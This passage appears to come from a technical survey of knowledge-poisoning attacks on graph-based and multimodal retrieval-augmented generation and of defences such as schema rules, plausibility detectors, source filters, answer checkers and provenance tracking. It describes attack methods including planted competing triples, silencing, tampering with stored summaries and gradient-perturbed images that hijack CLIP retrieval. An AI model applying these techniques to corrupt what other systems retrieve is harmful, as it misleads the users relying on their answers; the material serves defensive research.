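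An attacker who knows the rule can still attach many records to the victim's seeds, so the walker keeps stepping into them and back instead of moving on. Fei and colleagues call this silencing. In their conversation data, silencing could push out the correct record on at most 9.7% of questions. When it did, one of the attacker's own records usually appeared in the results, where a check on authors could catch it. The rule also depends on knowing who wrote each edge, and it limits each writer separately, so an attacker with many accounts could do more.

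### Attacks that break connections

An attacker can also make genuine records harder to find by breaking the paths to them. Yan, Xu and Li published such an attack, BadGraph, at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026. According to He, it isolates an entity's neighbourhood in the graph. Fei and colleagues group it with attacks whose planted content reaches the generator, so checking who wrote that content could trace it, unlike selection steering.

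*GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) tested the effect of missing connections more directly. Removing triples that connect different parts of the graph consistently reduced the retrieval of supporting facts across three sets of multi-fact questions. In the running example, removing the link between the observatory and Marovia would leave the passage about the crown intact but harder to reach. An attacker who can only add material cannot delete that link.

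*LogicPoison*, by Xiao, Chen and colleagues, breaks connections in the graph by swapping entities of the same type in the source text before the system extracts the graph. The altered text may also reach the generator. *Hop-Decayed Influence* describes an attack that tampers with the stored summaries and scores that guide the search, leaving the graph's facts unchanged. The attacker needs write access after indexing, which someone who can only publish a document does not have. According to the paper, some GraphRAG systems keep summaries in plain files and scores in unprotected caches, with no separate check for tampering.

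## Schema constraints and error detection as filters

An operator can also filter a graph by the content of its triples. A schema constraint excludes triples that break a rule about what the graph may contain. An error detector scores each triple and flags the least plausible ones. Neither needs a record of who wrote the triple.

### Writing the rules

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published a language for such rules in 2017, the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL). A SHACL shape describes what a correct entry looks like. This one covers countries:

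```
ex:CountryShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass ex:Country ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path ex:currency ;
        sh:class ex:Currency ;
        sh:maxCount 1
    ] .
```

A schema can require that everything recorded as a country's currency belong to the class of currencies, and that each country have only one. Wikidata has its own system, in which editors attach constraints to properties (its term for relations). The table shows the main kinds of rule.

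| Kind of rule | Example | In SHACL | On Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of subject | Only a country or territory has a currency | `sh:targetSubjectsOf` with `sh:class` | Subject type constraint |
| Type of object | The object of "currency" is a currency | `sh:class` | Value-type constraint |
| Single value | An observatory has one opening year | `sh:maxCount 1` | Single-value constraint |
| Disjoint classes | Nothing is both a person and a currency | `sh:not` | Conflicts-with constraint |
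| Value range | No observatory stands above 9,000 m | `sh:maxInclusive` | Range constraint |
| Date order | An observatory opens before it closes | `sh:lessThan` | Difference-within-range constraint |

A SHACL validator lists the violations it finds, and the operator decides whether a violation blocks the write. Wikidata saves edits that violate its constraints. It produces warnings and lists of suspect entries for editors to work through, and editors can record exceptions.

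Type rules depend on other triples in the same graph, where the validator looks up an entity's class. An attacker who wants the footballer Pia Lund to pass as Marovia's currency could first add "Pia Lund, instance of, currency". The rule on disjoint classes would catch this, since the graph already lists her as a person. It would not catch a newly invented entity, whose only class is the one the attacker gave it.

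### Five false triples

Suppose the graph correctly records that the Velden Observatory opened in 1931 and that Marovia uses the crown. All the example rules in the table apply, and the operator lets a country have several currencies. An attacker tries to add five false triples.

| False triple | Result |
|---|---|
| Marovia, currency, Pia Lund | Caught, because a person is not a currency |
| Velden Observatory, elevation, 42,000 m | Caught, because the value is out of range |
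| Velden Observatory, closing year, 1890 | Caught, because the observatory opened in 1931 |
| Velden Observatory, opening year, 1951 | Flagged as a second value, but the rule cannot identify the wrong one |
| Marovia, currency, Ostrian florin | Passes every rule |

When two opening years conflict, a store that rejects any write that breaks a rule keeps whichever year was recorded first. It rejects the attacker's 1951 if the true year, 1931, is already recorded, but it rejects 1931 if the attacker added 1951 first.

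The florin passes the type rule because it is a currency and Marovia is a country. The operator could allow only one currency per country, as the SHACL example does, but Panama uses both the balboa and the US dollar. Wikidata's single-value constraint can also be set to accept several values with different start dates, so that the graph can hold past currencies. An attacker then only has to supply a start date, which an invented update includes anyway. The edit that made "Despacito" Bulgaria's national anthem would also have passed a type rule that required only a song.

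GragPoison's competing relations also pass type rules, because each false object has the same type as the true one. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a false relation links the malware Stuxnet to process hollowing instead of DLL injection. Both are techniques for running malicious code inside a legitimate program. Malware often uses several techniques, so a rule that allowed only one would be wrong. Many other relations also take several values.

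Graphs built from text often lack a schema. GraphRAG stores each relation as a free-text description, so a rule about "currency" has no fixed relation to apply to. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) assigns types to entities and requires every extracted fact to fit a schema, for example that a country has a currency. That would keep Pia Lund out of the graph, but it would allow both the florin and the crown.

### Scoring triples for plausibility

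Error detectors look for triples that do not fit the rest of the graph, even if they break no rule. One approach uses knowledge graph embeddings such as TransE and scores each triple by how far subject plus relation lands from the object:

$$\mathrm{score}(h,r,t) = -\lVert \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{t} \rVert_2$$

A perfect fit scores zero, and the operator deletes triples that score below some threshold. In an invented two-dimensional model, Marovia's vector plus the vector for "currency" is (1, 2).

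| Object | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Marovian crown | (1.1, 2.0) | −0.10 |
| Ostrian florin | (1.2, 1.9) | −0.22 |
| Pia Lund | (4.0, −1.0) | −4.24 |

A threshold of −1 removes Pia Lund and keeps both currencies. Training tends to place currencies near one another because they are objects of the same relation. To remove the florin, the operator would need a threshold above −0.22, which would probably also remove many true triples.

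Other detectors examine the graph around a triple. ODDBALL looks for entities with an unusual pattern of links immediately around them. Node2Vec takes random walks through the graph and gives similar vectors to entities that appear on the same walks, so a link between entities with very different vectors looks suspicious.

GragPoison's supporting relations could make such a check flag the true relation before the false one. In the earlier example graph, Marovia and the florin share one neighbour, Ostria, before the attack, and four after the attacker adds the three supporting entities. Marovia and its real currency, the crown, share none, because the crown has no other links. A detector that counted shared neighbours would therefore flag the crown before the florin.

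A language model can also check triples against what it learned in training or against documents. Relying on training works best for well-known public facts, while checking against documents fails if they come from the same poisoned collection. Liang and colleagues tried using the model's built-in knowledge and checking whether its reasoning was consistent, but GragPoison remained effective against both defenses.

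### Few false triples among many true ones

A detector's recall is the share of false triples that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged triples that are false. A detector needs good precision because an operator who deletes everything it flags also deletes any true triples among them.

High precision is hard to reach when poison is rare. Each extract that Zhao and colleagues poisoned had about 4,200 triples, 20 of them planted. A hypothetical detector that flags 90% of false triples and 2% of true ones would find 18 of the planted triples but also flag about 84 true ones, for a precision of 18%. If the same 20 triples were in a graph of a million, it would flag about 20,000 true ones, and precision would fall below 0.1%.

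The type of error used in a test matters just as much. Experimenters can easily make false triples by swapping in random entities, but many of these are as easy to spot as the Pia Lund example. They are also less harmful, as the tests by Zhao and colleagues showed. Good results on random errors therefore do not show that a detector would stop an attack.

### Falsehoods planted by the owner

*Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on deliberate falsehoods planted by the defender rather than an attacker. Its system, AURA, lets a company add false triples to its own graph so that a stolen copy gives wrong answers. Every entry carries an encrypted tag, and the company's system uses a secret key to remove the false ones before they reach the generator. A thief without the key has to find the false triples by other means, much like an operator whose poisoned graph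 has no record of sources.

AURA first looks for a small set of entities that touches every link in the graph, then creates false links and false entities around them. To make false links, it replaces the object of a true triple with others that a model such as TransE ranks highly, as in "Titanic, directed by, Martin Scorsese". To make false entities, it uses a language model to generate a name from the same category as the original and copies the original's links to it, as in "Sinking of the Lusitania, directed by, James Cameron". For each entity in the set, AURA keeps the candidate that changes the system's answers most.

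Wang and colleagues added 252,145 false triples to MetaQA, a graph of 134,741 facts about films, and measured how many each detector found.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | False triples found |
|---|---|---|
| ODDBALL | Pattern of links around an entity | 4.1% |
| Node2Vec | Similarity of linked entities | 3.3% |
| SEKA | Structure and meaning combined | 5.5% |
| TransE, trained on the clean graph | Plausibility score | 19.8% |

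TransE learned from the graph before the falsehoods were added, an advantage no thief would have. It still left about 202,000 of them, more than the number of genuine triples. Of the questions the thief's system had previously answered correctly, it got 94.7% wrong with the unfiltered graph, and filtering with TransE lowered that only to 82.3%. AURA selects false links that score well with the same kind of model, which helps explain why filtering didn't remove more of them.

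These figures measure only recall. Wang and colleagues do not report how many genuine triples the detectors flagged, so precision is unknown. A program that flagged 5% of the graph at random would also find about 5% of the false triples, so the first three results may be no better than chance.

This test is also unusual because about 65% of the triples in the altered graph were false, while ODDBALL and Node2Vec look for exceptions to what is normal in a graph. They might do better if only a few triples were planted, although precision would then be harder to achieve.

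Whether a detector finds a falsehood also seems to depend on what else is in the graph. The structural check found 20.7% of the falsehoods when AURA used only false entities, and the semantic check found 28.7% when AURA used only false links. When AURA used both, each check found less than 5%. If detection depended on each falsehood alone, at least one check should have found 12% or more, whatever the mixture.

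Wang and colleagues did not test schema constraints, which might have caught some of the falsehoods. Their example of retrieved material lists three release years for one film, and a rule allowing only one would flag them. The generator sometimes chose the correct year, apparently because a film has only one release date. But the rule would not show a thief which year to keep, and it would not work for directors or genres, since a film can have several.

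### A table of correct values

An operator who already has some correct values can check the graph against them. One such filter used an anchor table of 145 rows, built from the official British building guidance. Each row gives a subject, relation, comparison, value and unit. A row might give 800 mm as the minimum width of a certain escape stair. Before the generator answered, the filter deleted any relation in the prompt whose number violated a matching row.

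The filter had no measurable effect on the graph attack. Across 72 poisoned questions, each asked three times, the attack succeeded 15.7% of the time without the filter and 16.7% with it. Accuracy on those questions rose from 42.1% to 44.9%, which is within the range of 38.9% to 47.2% seen across repeats without any defence.

He gives several reasons. The table covered only 77 of the 150 benchmark questions, and it could be applied to the graph attack for only 67 of them. Explanations and lists do not fit into rows of numbers. The attack also made false claims about where a rule applied, so there was often no number to compare. Finally, the filter deleted only relations, so the planted text chunks stayed in the store, and nearly all of them were still cited in the answers' references.

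The comparison in each row also fails to detect wrong values that meet the requirement. If the row requires at least 800 mm, a planted value of 700 mm violates it, but 900 mm does not. The 900 mm value is safe, but a builder who followed it would make the stair wider than necessary.

He also tested an attack that tried to avoid the table by changing a value it did not cover. The attack found a suitable value for only 32 of the 72 questions, and even with no defence it succeeded in only one of 96 answers. Avoiding the table therefore made the attack less effective, but an attacker using the ordinary method did not need to avoid it. A table that covered every value might work better, but an operator who had one could answer many of the numerical questions directly from it.

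### Checking one hop at a time

*Defense against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) presents HoG-GRAG, which checks the steps of an answer instead of the whole graph. According to He, the method breaks a question into an ordered series of smaller ones, looks for signs of poisoning at each hop, and removes the entities and relations that seem compromised.

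For the observatory question, the first hop would look up where the observatory stands, and the second would look up what currency Marovia uses. The graph contains one answer for the first hop and two for the second, so the conflict is in the second. This narrows the search from the whole graph to a few relations and avoids flagging thousands of true triples unrelated to the question.

Detecting a conflict between two currencies does not show which one is correct. An attacker can also hide the conflict by inventing an update that dates the currencies to different periods. A check at each hop should work better against false triples that have no such explanation, like those Zhao and colleagues planted.

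### Deciding between facts when they arrive

Some systems check each new fact for conflicts before it can affect any answers. In *TOKI* (2026), a method for the memories of AI agents, two facts conflict if they have the same subject and relation but different objects, and are true during overlapping periods. In its example, the record of a patient named Alice lists penicillin as her medication from March, and a later entry lists amoxicillin.

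Taken literally, this definition treats every relation as single-valued, although Alice could be taking both drugs. It may also miss an invented update. If the system accepts the false page and ends the crown's period on the day the florin's begins, the periods do not overlap, so there is no contradiction.

Different kinds of disagreement call for different treatment. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes facts that have changed, that someone has corrected, and that are true in different contexts. It warns against always keeping the newest fact. *MemGraphRAG* adds facts that differ in their level of detail. One document may place the observatory in Marovia and another in a particular Marovian town, and both can be right.

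Systems also differ in how they choose a winner:

- *MedKGent* (2025), which builds a medical graph from research papers, raises its confidence in a triple each time another paper repeats it. When triples conflict, a language model chooses between them, taking confidence and date into account.
- In *KARMA* (2025), a language model can discard a new triple that conflicts with an old one, send it to an expert or add it with caution. If both have high confidence, its instructions call for a manual check.
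- *WorldDB* (2026) matches new facts to existing entities and reconciles them before storing anything. It can flag a contradiction or mark the old fact as no longer valid.
- *MoM* (2026) tested updates under the rule that the last write wins, and left conflicts between sources of different authority to future work.

An attacker can influence most of these decisions. Several planted papers would raise MedKGent's confidence in a false triple, and a recent date could also help. Under last-write-wins, the attacker only has to make the most recent write. Marking old facts as invalid carries the risk already seen in Graphiti, where one contradicting message could expire a correct fact. KARMA's expert review is harder to manipulate, provided the expert checks a source outside the collection.

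Strict checks work against entries that break explicit rules. *Quipu* (Brown, 2026) describes a graph store that checks the graph that each write would produce and cancels the write if that graph breaks a rule. This catches new triples that are each acceptable alone but not together, such as two locations for something that can have only one.

In a scripted test with 100 correct writes and six faulty ones, all six faults remained when the checks were off, and none remained when they were on. The faults included a missing source, an undeclared relation and writes to parts of the graph that the writer had no permission to change. None was a plausible false fact from an authorised writer, so the test does not show whether the store would block the florin claim.

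### True facts that break the rules

Stricter rules reject more true facts. When Croatia adopted the euro, a rule that allowed one currency per country would have rejected the new fact until someone removed the kuna or gave it an end date. A fixed list of relations likewise excludes any fact that needs a relation not on the list. The added processing time is a smaller problem. In Brown's test, the checks roughly doubled the time per write, to 2.7 milliseconds.

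Brown argues that strict rules are practical when AI agents write the entries, because the store returns a reason for each refusal and the agent can correct its entry and try again. This helps honest writers who have left out a required field, but it also shows an attacker which rule a false triple broke. If a rule is wrong, the store will keep refusing true facts that break it until someone changes the rule.

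Even a simple duplicate filter can block real updates. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test in which such a filter rejected 206 of 400 writes before the contradiction detector could check them. The detector found only 98 of 200 contradictions, and the paper attributes the entire shortfall to the filter. An update that changes one value leaves most of the sentence unchanged, which may be why the filter misclassified so many updates as duplicates.

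Human review would avoid losing true facts, but it takes work. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of the 22,751 relations in He's graph, someone would have to check about 455 correct relations against the building guidance, and the detector might still miss a false relation of the right type.

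## Provenance, access control and refusal as defences

Schema constraints and error detectors check a claim's content, but an operator can also check its source. The invented page about the Ostrian florin names a real currency and gives a plausible reason for the change, but it comes from an unvetted website. RAND's *Data Provenance* recommends filters that let a system answer only from vetted documents.

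Such a filter is simple to apply to a text store, where each chunk comes from one document, but a single description in a graph built from text can merge material from many documents. According to Microsoft's documentation, GraphRAG keeps a list of the text chunks each community represents, but the list covers the community as a whole. If nine genuine pages and one planted page contributed to the material on Marovia, the list does not show which sentence came from the planted page, so the operator has to trust or distrust all the material together.

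### Defences tried on GragPoison

Liang and colleagues tested four defences against GragPoison that ignore sources, and all four were weak.

- **Paraphrasing the question.** GPT-4o reworded each question in five ways, which lowered success by at most 2.9 percentage points. A reworded question about Stuxnet still names Stuxnet, so it leads to the same entities and relations.
- **Using the model's own knowledge.** Removing part of the prompt that ties answers to the retrieved material lowered success by 0.9 to 5.8 points. The new prompt allowed the model to use what it knew but did not ask it to check the retrieved claims.
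- **Comparing lines of reasoning.** GraphRAG answered each question three times with some randomness, and a model checked whether the reasoning agreed. This stopped roughly 10% of attacks on the geography and medicine questions and was ineffective on computer security.
- **Measuring perplexity.** For poison written by GPT-4o, perplexity separated false text from genuine text hardly better than guessing (an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance). It did better on text from a Llama model, but catching 80% of that poison meant flagging 60% of the clean text.

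Credibility labels worked much better. The researchers added a sentence to each text rating its trustworthiness, 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones. GragPoison's success rate on MuSiQue fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. However, they assigned the labels knowing which texts were poison. An operator wouldn't know that, and would sometimes give a planted page a high score or a genuine one a low score. The result therefore shows only how well accurate labels work. Some of the remaining 45.7% may be ordinary mistakes, since any wrong answer counted as a success.

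To work as a defence, a source label also has to outweigh repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting tables about fictional people, places and products, each with a named source. Most models preferred tables from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media accounts. But when the social media table appeared twice, all 13 preferred it to the government's, even if both copies came from the same account. Instructing the models to judge the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original preference.

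GragPoison plants several versions of each claim, so it could benefit from this weakness. Combining the copies might help, because when Schuster and colleagues listed two social media accounts above a single table, the models still preferred the government source. Graph systems already combine repeated claims, but they would have to keep each claim's sources attached.

### Three layers in eight combinations

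He tested a filter that uses sources directly, alone and together with two other defences. It ranks each text chunk $c$ for a question $q$ by

$$\text{score} = \alpha M + \beta T - \gamma O$$

The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed in advance, and $M$ is LightRAG's own similarity score. The trust score $T$ is 2 for a chunk from an approved document whose hash matches the one on record, and −1 for a chunk from an unlisted document. A hash is a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The outlier score $O$ is higher for chunks that look unusual or that only one retrieval method finds. All approved documents get the same trust score, so $T$ does not affect how they rank against each other, but it pushes unlisted chunks below the cut-off.

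The second layer was the anchor table of correct values. The third was an answer checker, a small language model that compared each sentence of the answer with the sources cited for it. If the sources did not support a sentence, or any of them contradicted it, the checker replaced the answer with advice to consult the original regulations.

The experiment tested all eight combinations against the graph attack, with 72 poisoned questions and 78 others, each asked three times. In the table, a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

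| Layers switched on | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions correct | Other questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Anchor table | 16.7% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
| Answer checker | 4.6% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Source filter and anchor table | 1.9% | 1% | 84% | 91% |
| Source filter and checker | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |
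| Anchor table and checker | 4.6% | 69% | 7% | 18% |
| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% | 23% |

The source filter was the only layer that clearly helped. It doubled accuracy on the poisoned questions and refused none of them. It pushed down documents that were not on the list without checking whether they were true, so it would also have pushed down a true document that was not listed.

The checker lowered attack success mainly by refusing to answer. In this run it never found a contradiction, and it refused only when it could not confirm a sentence. The set-up was partly to blame, because LightRAG cites whole files and the checker had to compare each sentence with many unrelated chunks. More precise citations might reduce the refusals, but the checker would still accept false answers supported by planted passages, because it measures only whether the cited text supports the answer. With the source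 filter off, 110 of the 115 wrong answers that passed the check cited a planted passage, and the checker gave these higher confidence than correct answers.

Citations can also leave out material that affected an answer. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) found that when agents explore a graph, entities they visit but do not cite could influence the result. The attacks that got past the source filter did not appear in the citations either, because they arrived through descriptions.

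### A zero that comes from refusing

Under the usual scoring rule, a refusal counts as a failed attack, so a system that refused every question would be useless but have an attack success rate of 0%.

The zero for the combined source filter and checker is misleading because the system refused most of the poisoned questions. It answered 23% of them and got 84% of those answers right, so it was correct on only 19% of all the poisoned questions, less than half the rate of the system with no defence. It also answered only 32% of the other questions correctly, down from 90%.

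Before the experiment, he had set a target of halving the attack's success rate and bringing it to 10% or less. Six of the seven defended combinations met it, four of them largely by refusing to answer. The success rate alone cannot distinguish those four from the two that kept answering, so readers also need the refusal rate and the accuracy on questions that nobody attacked.

A system could instead refuse only when the model is unsure, but this would probably fail too. In a separate test of the text attack without defences, the model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. It gave the top rating to 134 of its answers to the targeted questions, and only 12% of those 134 were correct.

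### Why the layers' effects do not add up

The source filter raised accuracy on poisoned questions by 43.5 points when it was the only layer, but by 14.8 points when the checker was also on. The difference measures how the two layers interact:

$$(19.4 - 4.6) - (85.6 - 42.1) = -28.7 \text{ points}$$

The filter removes planted passages, so the generator gives more correct answers, but the checker then withholds most of them. This is why the checker caused a loss of 37.5 points alone and 66.2 points when added to the filter. Each layer's effect depends on whether the other is on, so testing each layer alone cannot predict how the two will perform together.

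The anchor table made no measurable difference in any combination. Two reruns after corrections to the checker and the anchor layer gave similar overall results. The source filter alone again reached about 84%, and no combination that included the checker exceeded 15%.

### The cost to genuine documents

In the main test, every genuine document was on the approved list, so the filter had little chance to do harm. A separate test on an index without poison found no change in accuracy, but the 95% confidence bound included a loss of up to 4.64 points, just inside the preset limit of five. The result also depended on the outlier term. A version that compared chunks with the results of a different graph search lost 32 points, even though every document was approved.

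The more realistic drawback is that the list can exclude genuine documents that nobody has approved yet. Leaving a real amendment off the list did not measurably reduce the accuracy of He's system (17 of 20 questions correct, against 16 with the amendment approved), but only because the amendment's wording still reached the generator through descriptions.

Closing that loophole by extending the filter to descriptions would block the poison that got through, but it would also block the amendment. Until somebody approved the document, accuracy might fall close to the 3 out of 20 that LightRAG scored without it.

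### How far the adaptive test goes

An attacker who knew about the defence tried to get around it by writing a version of the poison for each layer. One version aimed to improve its similarity and outlier scores, one moved the false value to something the anchor table did not cover, and one placed the false claim beside a sentence that supported it, to pass the checker.

None of the attacks succeeded against the full defence on most repeats of any question, but this is little evidence of how well the second and third layers work, because the source filter kept every planted chunk out of the prompt. An attacker cannot get a document onto the approved list by improving its wording.

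In a later test, only the checker was switched on. Of 213 answers, 5 got past it with the ordinary poison, 17 with the poison designed to fool it, and 18 with the poison designed for the source filter, which was off. The increase from 5 to 17 therefore cannot be attributed to designing the poison to fool the checker. The attacker also had only one attempt. The checker's verdicts on 355 planted passages were recorded but never used to revise the passages.

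The test therefore covers an attacker who writes once and cannot get a document approved, but not one who keeps revising, writes specifically for the unfiltered descriptions, or corrupts a document before approval.

### Carrying sources through the graph

To filter descriptions, a system has to track sources while it builds the graph. Several newer designs do this for individual facts. *PAGE-RAG* (2026) stores each edge with its source, the sentence and the reason for the link, and *ColGraphRAG* (2026) records the document, page, image or table behind each node and edge. *GURU* (2026) merges mentions of the same object but keeps the evidence for each mention separate.

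*GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) traces whole answers. It gives each extracted statement its own identifier and links it to the exact words it came from, so two documents that state the same fact produce two separate entries. A database query then computes the answer, along with a formula that shows which statements were used to produce it.

In the running example, let $o$ be the statement that the Velden Observatory is in Marovia, $c_1$ and $c_2$ two genuine statements that Marovia uses the crown, and $f$ the planted statement about the florin. The two possible answers have these formulas:

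$$\text{crown: } o \otimes (c_1 \oplus c_2) \qquad\qquad \text{florin: } o \otimes f$$

The symbol $\otimes$ joins statements that are all required for the answer, and $\oplus$ joins alternatives. If the operator withdraws the planted page, $f$ disappears and so does the florin answer. Losing either $c_1$ or $c_2$ would leave the crown answer in place.

The system produced a complete trace for 311 of 400 test questions and returned no answer for most of the others. The test was easier than normal use because the model that built the graphs and queries had access to the expected answers. A trace shows where a statement came from, but not whether it is right. In one case, the system correctly named India as a film director's country, even though the word it cited, "Indian", described the film.

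This approach avoids merged descriptions and summaries, since the answer comes straight from the query. GraphRAG would need a way to keep trust information attached to text after a model rewrites it. Ouyang and Hou (2026) tackle that problem for AI agents' memories in *MemLineage*. They point out that digital signatures are not enough. An agent that saves a summary of a malicious web page signs that summary, so the signature is valid even though the content came from the attacker.

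MemLineage therefore also records which earlier entries influenced each new one, and how strongly. An entry becomes distrusted if a distrusted entry influenced it by more than a set amount. The agent can still read a distrusted entry but may not use it to justify a sensitive action such as a payment. In a scripted test without live models, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, and MemLineage stopped all three.

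The trail can weaken if a claim is rewritten many times. In one of their scenarios, its measured strength starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further link. By the fifth link it is $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$, so a threshold of 0.3 would miss it. GraphRAG could produce a chain that long, because it can rewrite a claim when extracting it, when merging descriptions and at each level of summaries.

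*ClawMMU* (2026), another design for agents, avoids the threshold by giving derived material the lowest authority of any of its inputs. Applied to GraphRAG, this rule would make a summary untrusted as soon as one unapproved page contributed to it. An attacker could then make the summaries of many communities untrusted by mentioning their best-known entities. An operator could prevent that by building a separate set of descriptions and summaries from approved documents only, though this would require more calls to the language model. Liang and colleagues outline a design for GraphRAG that attaches trust scores to entities, relations and summaries, but they tested only the simple labels.

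### What admission control would need

The more direct solution is to check documents before the system extracts anything from them. An unapproved document then produces no chunks, relations or descriptions to filter later. He recommends keeping a signed list of approved documents, authenticating and logging each addition, and letting only privileged users add documents. The operator would also have to restrict direct writes to the graph, or an attacker could bypass the list.

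The approval step has to examine the source as well as the text. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues, 2026) describes MAGG, a system that admits a triple only after a recorded decision, with an owner, evidence and an audit log. Language-model reviewers check whether the document supports the triple. This made extraction more accurate, but it would miss a planted page about the florin, because the page does support the triple taken from it. To catch the false claim, a reviewer would have to check with Marovia's central bank or another independent authority whether the change had happened.

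Each approved document also needs an edition and an effective date. Otherwise the system may mix an old rule with its replacement, or present a future rule as current, as LightRAG did in one of five test questions on its larger collections. Everything extracted from the document has to stay linked to it, so that the operator can remove that material if the approval turns out to be a mistake.

Read permissions offer less protection against poisoning. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that checks the user's authorisation at each hop through a graph. These checks protect confidential records, but they don't stop a false triple in a part of the graph the user is allowed to read.

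Admission control suits building regulations because a government department issues them and can confirm which documents are genuine. It is much harder to apply to a collection drawn from the open web. For example, an operator who approves Wikipedia as a source is also approving text from anyone who can edit an article before the system next copies it.

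## Poisoned image-text pairs

An attacker can poison a collection of captioned images by falsifying the images, the captions or both. A system may use the image to retrieve a record and the caption to answer from it, or the reverse, so the false claim does not have to be in the part that gets the record retrieved.

### How a question finds a picture

Most of these systems use OpenAI's CLIP or a model built like it. CLIP has two networks, one that embeds images and one that embeds text. OpenAI trained them together on captioned images so that each image's embedding would be close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. A system can therefore search for photographs by comparing their embeddings directly with that of a written question. For example, the embedding of "What colour is the dome of the Velden Observatory?" should lie near those of photographs of observatories.

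The system that Ha and colleagues attacked keeps the five closest images and their captions. It then prompts a reranker, a language model that can read images, to judge whether each one is relevant, and passes the one or two with the highest probability of a "Yes" to the generator. In some tests, the system skips the reranker and passes the closest images directly to the generator.

The similarity search has a weakness that text retrieval lacks. An attacker who wants a passage to match a question has to change its words, and a reader can see them. An image consists of a great many numbers, and the attacker can change each of them by an amount too small to notice. Let $S$ be the similarity between image and question, $g_p$ the rate at which $S$ changes with the pixel value $p$, and $\delta_p$ the change to that value. If no change exceeds $\epsilon$, the total effect is roughly

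$$\Delta S \approx \sum_p g_p\,\delta_p \;\leq\; \epsilon \sum_p |g_p|$$

The version of CLIP in these tests reads images of 336 by 336 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 338,688 numbers in total. If an attacker changes every number slightly in the right direction, and each change adds only a millionth to the similarity, the total gain is 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1. A picture of a beach can then match a question about an observatory while still looking like a beach. According to *DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a genuine record scores well because of its content, while a doctored one does so because the encoder is so sensitive to small changes in its input.

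### A false picture for one question

MM-PoisonRAG, a framework by Ha and colleagues, includes a local attack on one question and a global attack on all questions. The local attack adds one image-text pair per question. GPT-4 chooses a wrong answer and writes a caption that fits it, and an image generator makes a picture from the caption, so the text and image support the same wrong answer. For the observatory, the caption might describe a green dome under a clear sky, and the picture would show one.

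That version needs no access to the system. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can also adjust the picture to raise its similarity to the question $Q$:

$$I_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Bigl(I_t + \alpha\,\nabla_{I_t} \cos\bigl(f_I(I_t),\, f_T(Q)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $I_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the networks that embed images and text, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. Fifty steps were enough. The operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ limits how far the image can move from the original picture, bringing it back within the limit if a step takes it too far.

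The table shows the results on 125 questions from MultimodalQA, a public benchmark, with LLaVA as both reranker and generator. Without an attack, the system answered between 51% and 59% of these questions correctly.

| Set-up | Plain picture: retrieved | Plain picture: false answer given | Adjusted picture: retrieved | Adjusted picture: false answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranker | 36% | 22% | 89% | 57% |
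| Reranker looks at images | 43% | 37% | 61% | 47% |
| Reranker looks at images and captions | 55% | 40% | 74% | 49% |

The reranker weakened one version of the attack and strengthened the other. It does not use CLIP's similarity score, so the hidden adjustments did not help the poisoned image, and the reranker often ranked the genuine image higher. The other version uses a plain picture of a green dome, which only has to be among the five closest images to reach the reranker. It then ranks well because the picture and caption were made to fit the question exactly.

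On WebQA, a larger benchmark, the adjusted picture reached the generator almost every time, but the system gave the attacker's answer to only 23% of the questions. Ha and colleagues explain that the generator receives two records on this benchmark, so a genuine one can accompany the false one. The system was also weak without an attack, answering only 26% of the questions correctly.

Two features of the experiment favoured the attacker. Ha and colleagues kept only questions that two models had both answered wrongly without retrieval, so nothing the models already knew would contradict the false picture. They also built the store from the records for the benchmark's questions, so each false pair had few close competitors.

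They report that the adjusted pictures transfer well to retrievers other than those used to adjust them. With OpenCLIP, a separately trained version of CLIP, the adjusted pictures succeeded on 33% to 46% of questions, but the plain pictures succeeded on 27% to 38%, so the adjustment added only four to eight points. An attacker without access to the retriever gains most from a convincing picture and much less from hidden changes to it.

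### One entry near the centre of all questions

The global attack aims to spoil every answer. It starts from an image of random noise and raises the sum of its similarities to all $d$ questions:

$$J_{\text{match}} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \cos\bigl(f_I(I),\, f_T(Q_i)\bigr)$$

If $u$ is the image's embedding and $q_i$ that of each question, all scaled to length one, a cosine is just a dot product, and the sum becomes

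$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} u \cdot q_i = d\,(u \cdot \bar{q})$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the average of the questions' embeddings. The sum is largest when the image points in the same direction as that average, so the attack drives the image towards the centre of all the questions.

CLIP makes it possible for a single image to match every question this well, though no ordinary text passage could. Training brings matching images and captions closer together, but images as a group still occupy a different region from text. Suppose, for illustration, that a question has a similarity of 0.3 with the best genuine photograph and 0.7 with the average question. An image that gets most of the way into the questions' region would then score higher than every genuine photograph for every question, even if it depicted nothing.

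With access only to the retriever, Ha and colleagues added five such images, each captioned as relevant to any question. The correct image then reached the generator for 1.6% of the MultimodalQA questions and none of the WebQA questions. With LLaVA and no reranker, accuracy fell from 59% to 9% on MultimodalQA and from 26% to 13% on WebQA.

An attacker with full access to all three models can combine three goals in a single image:

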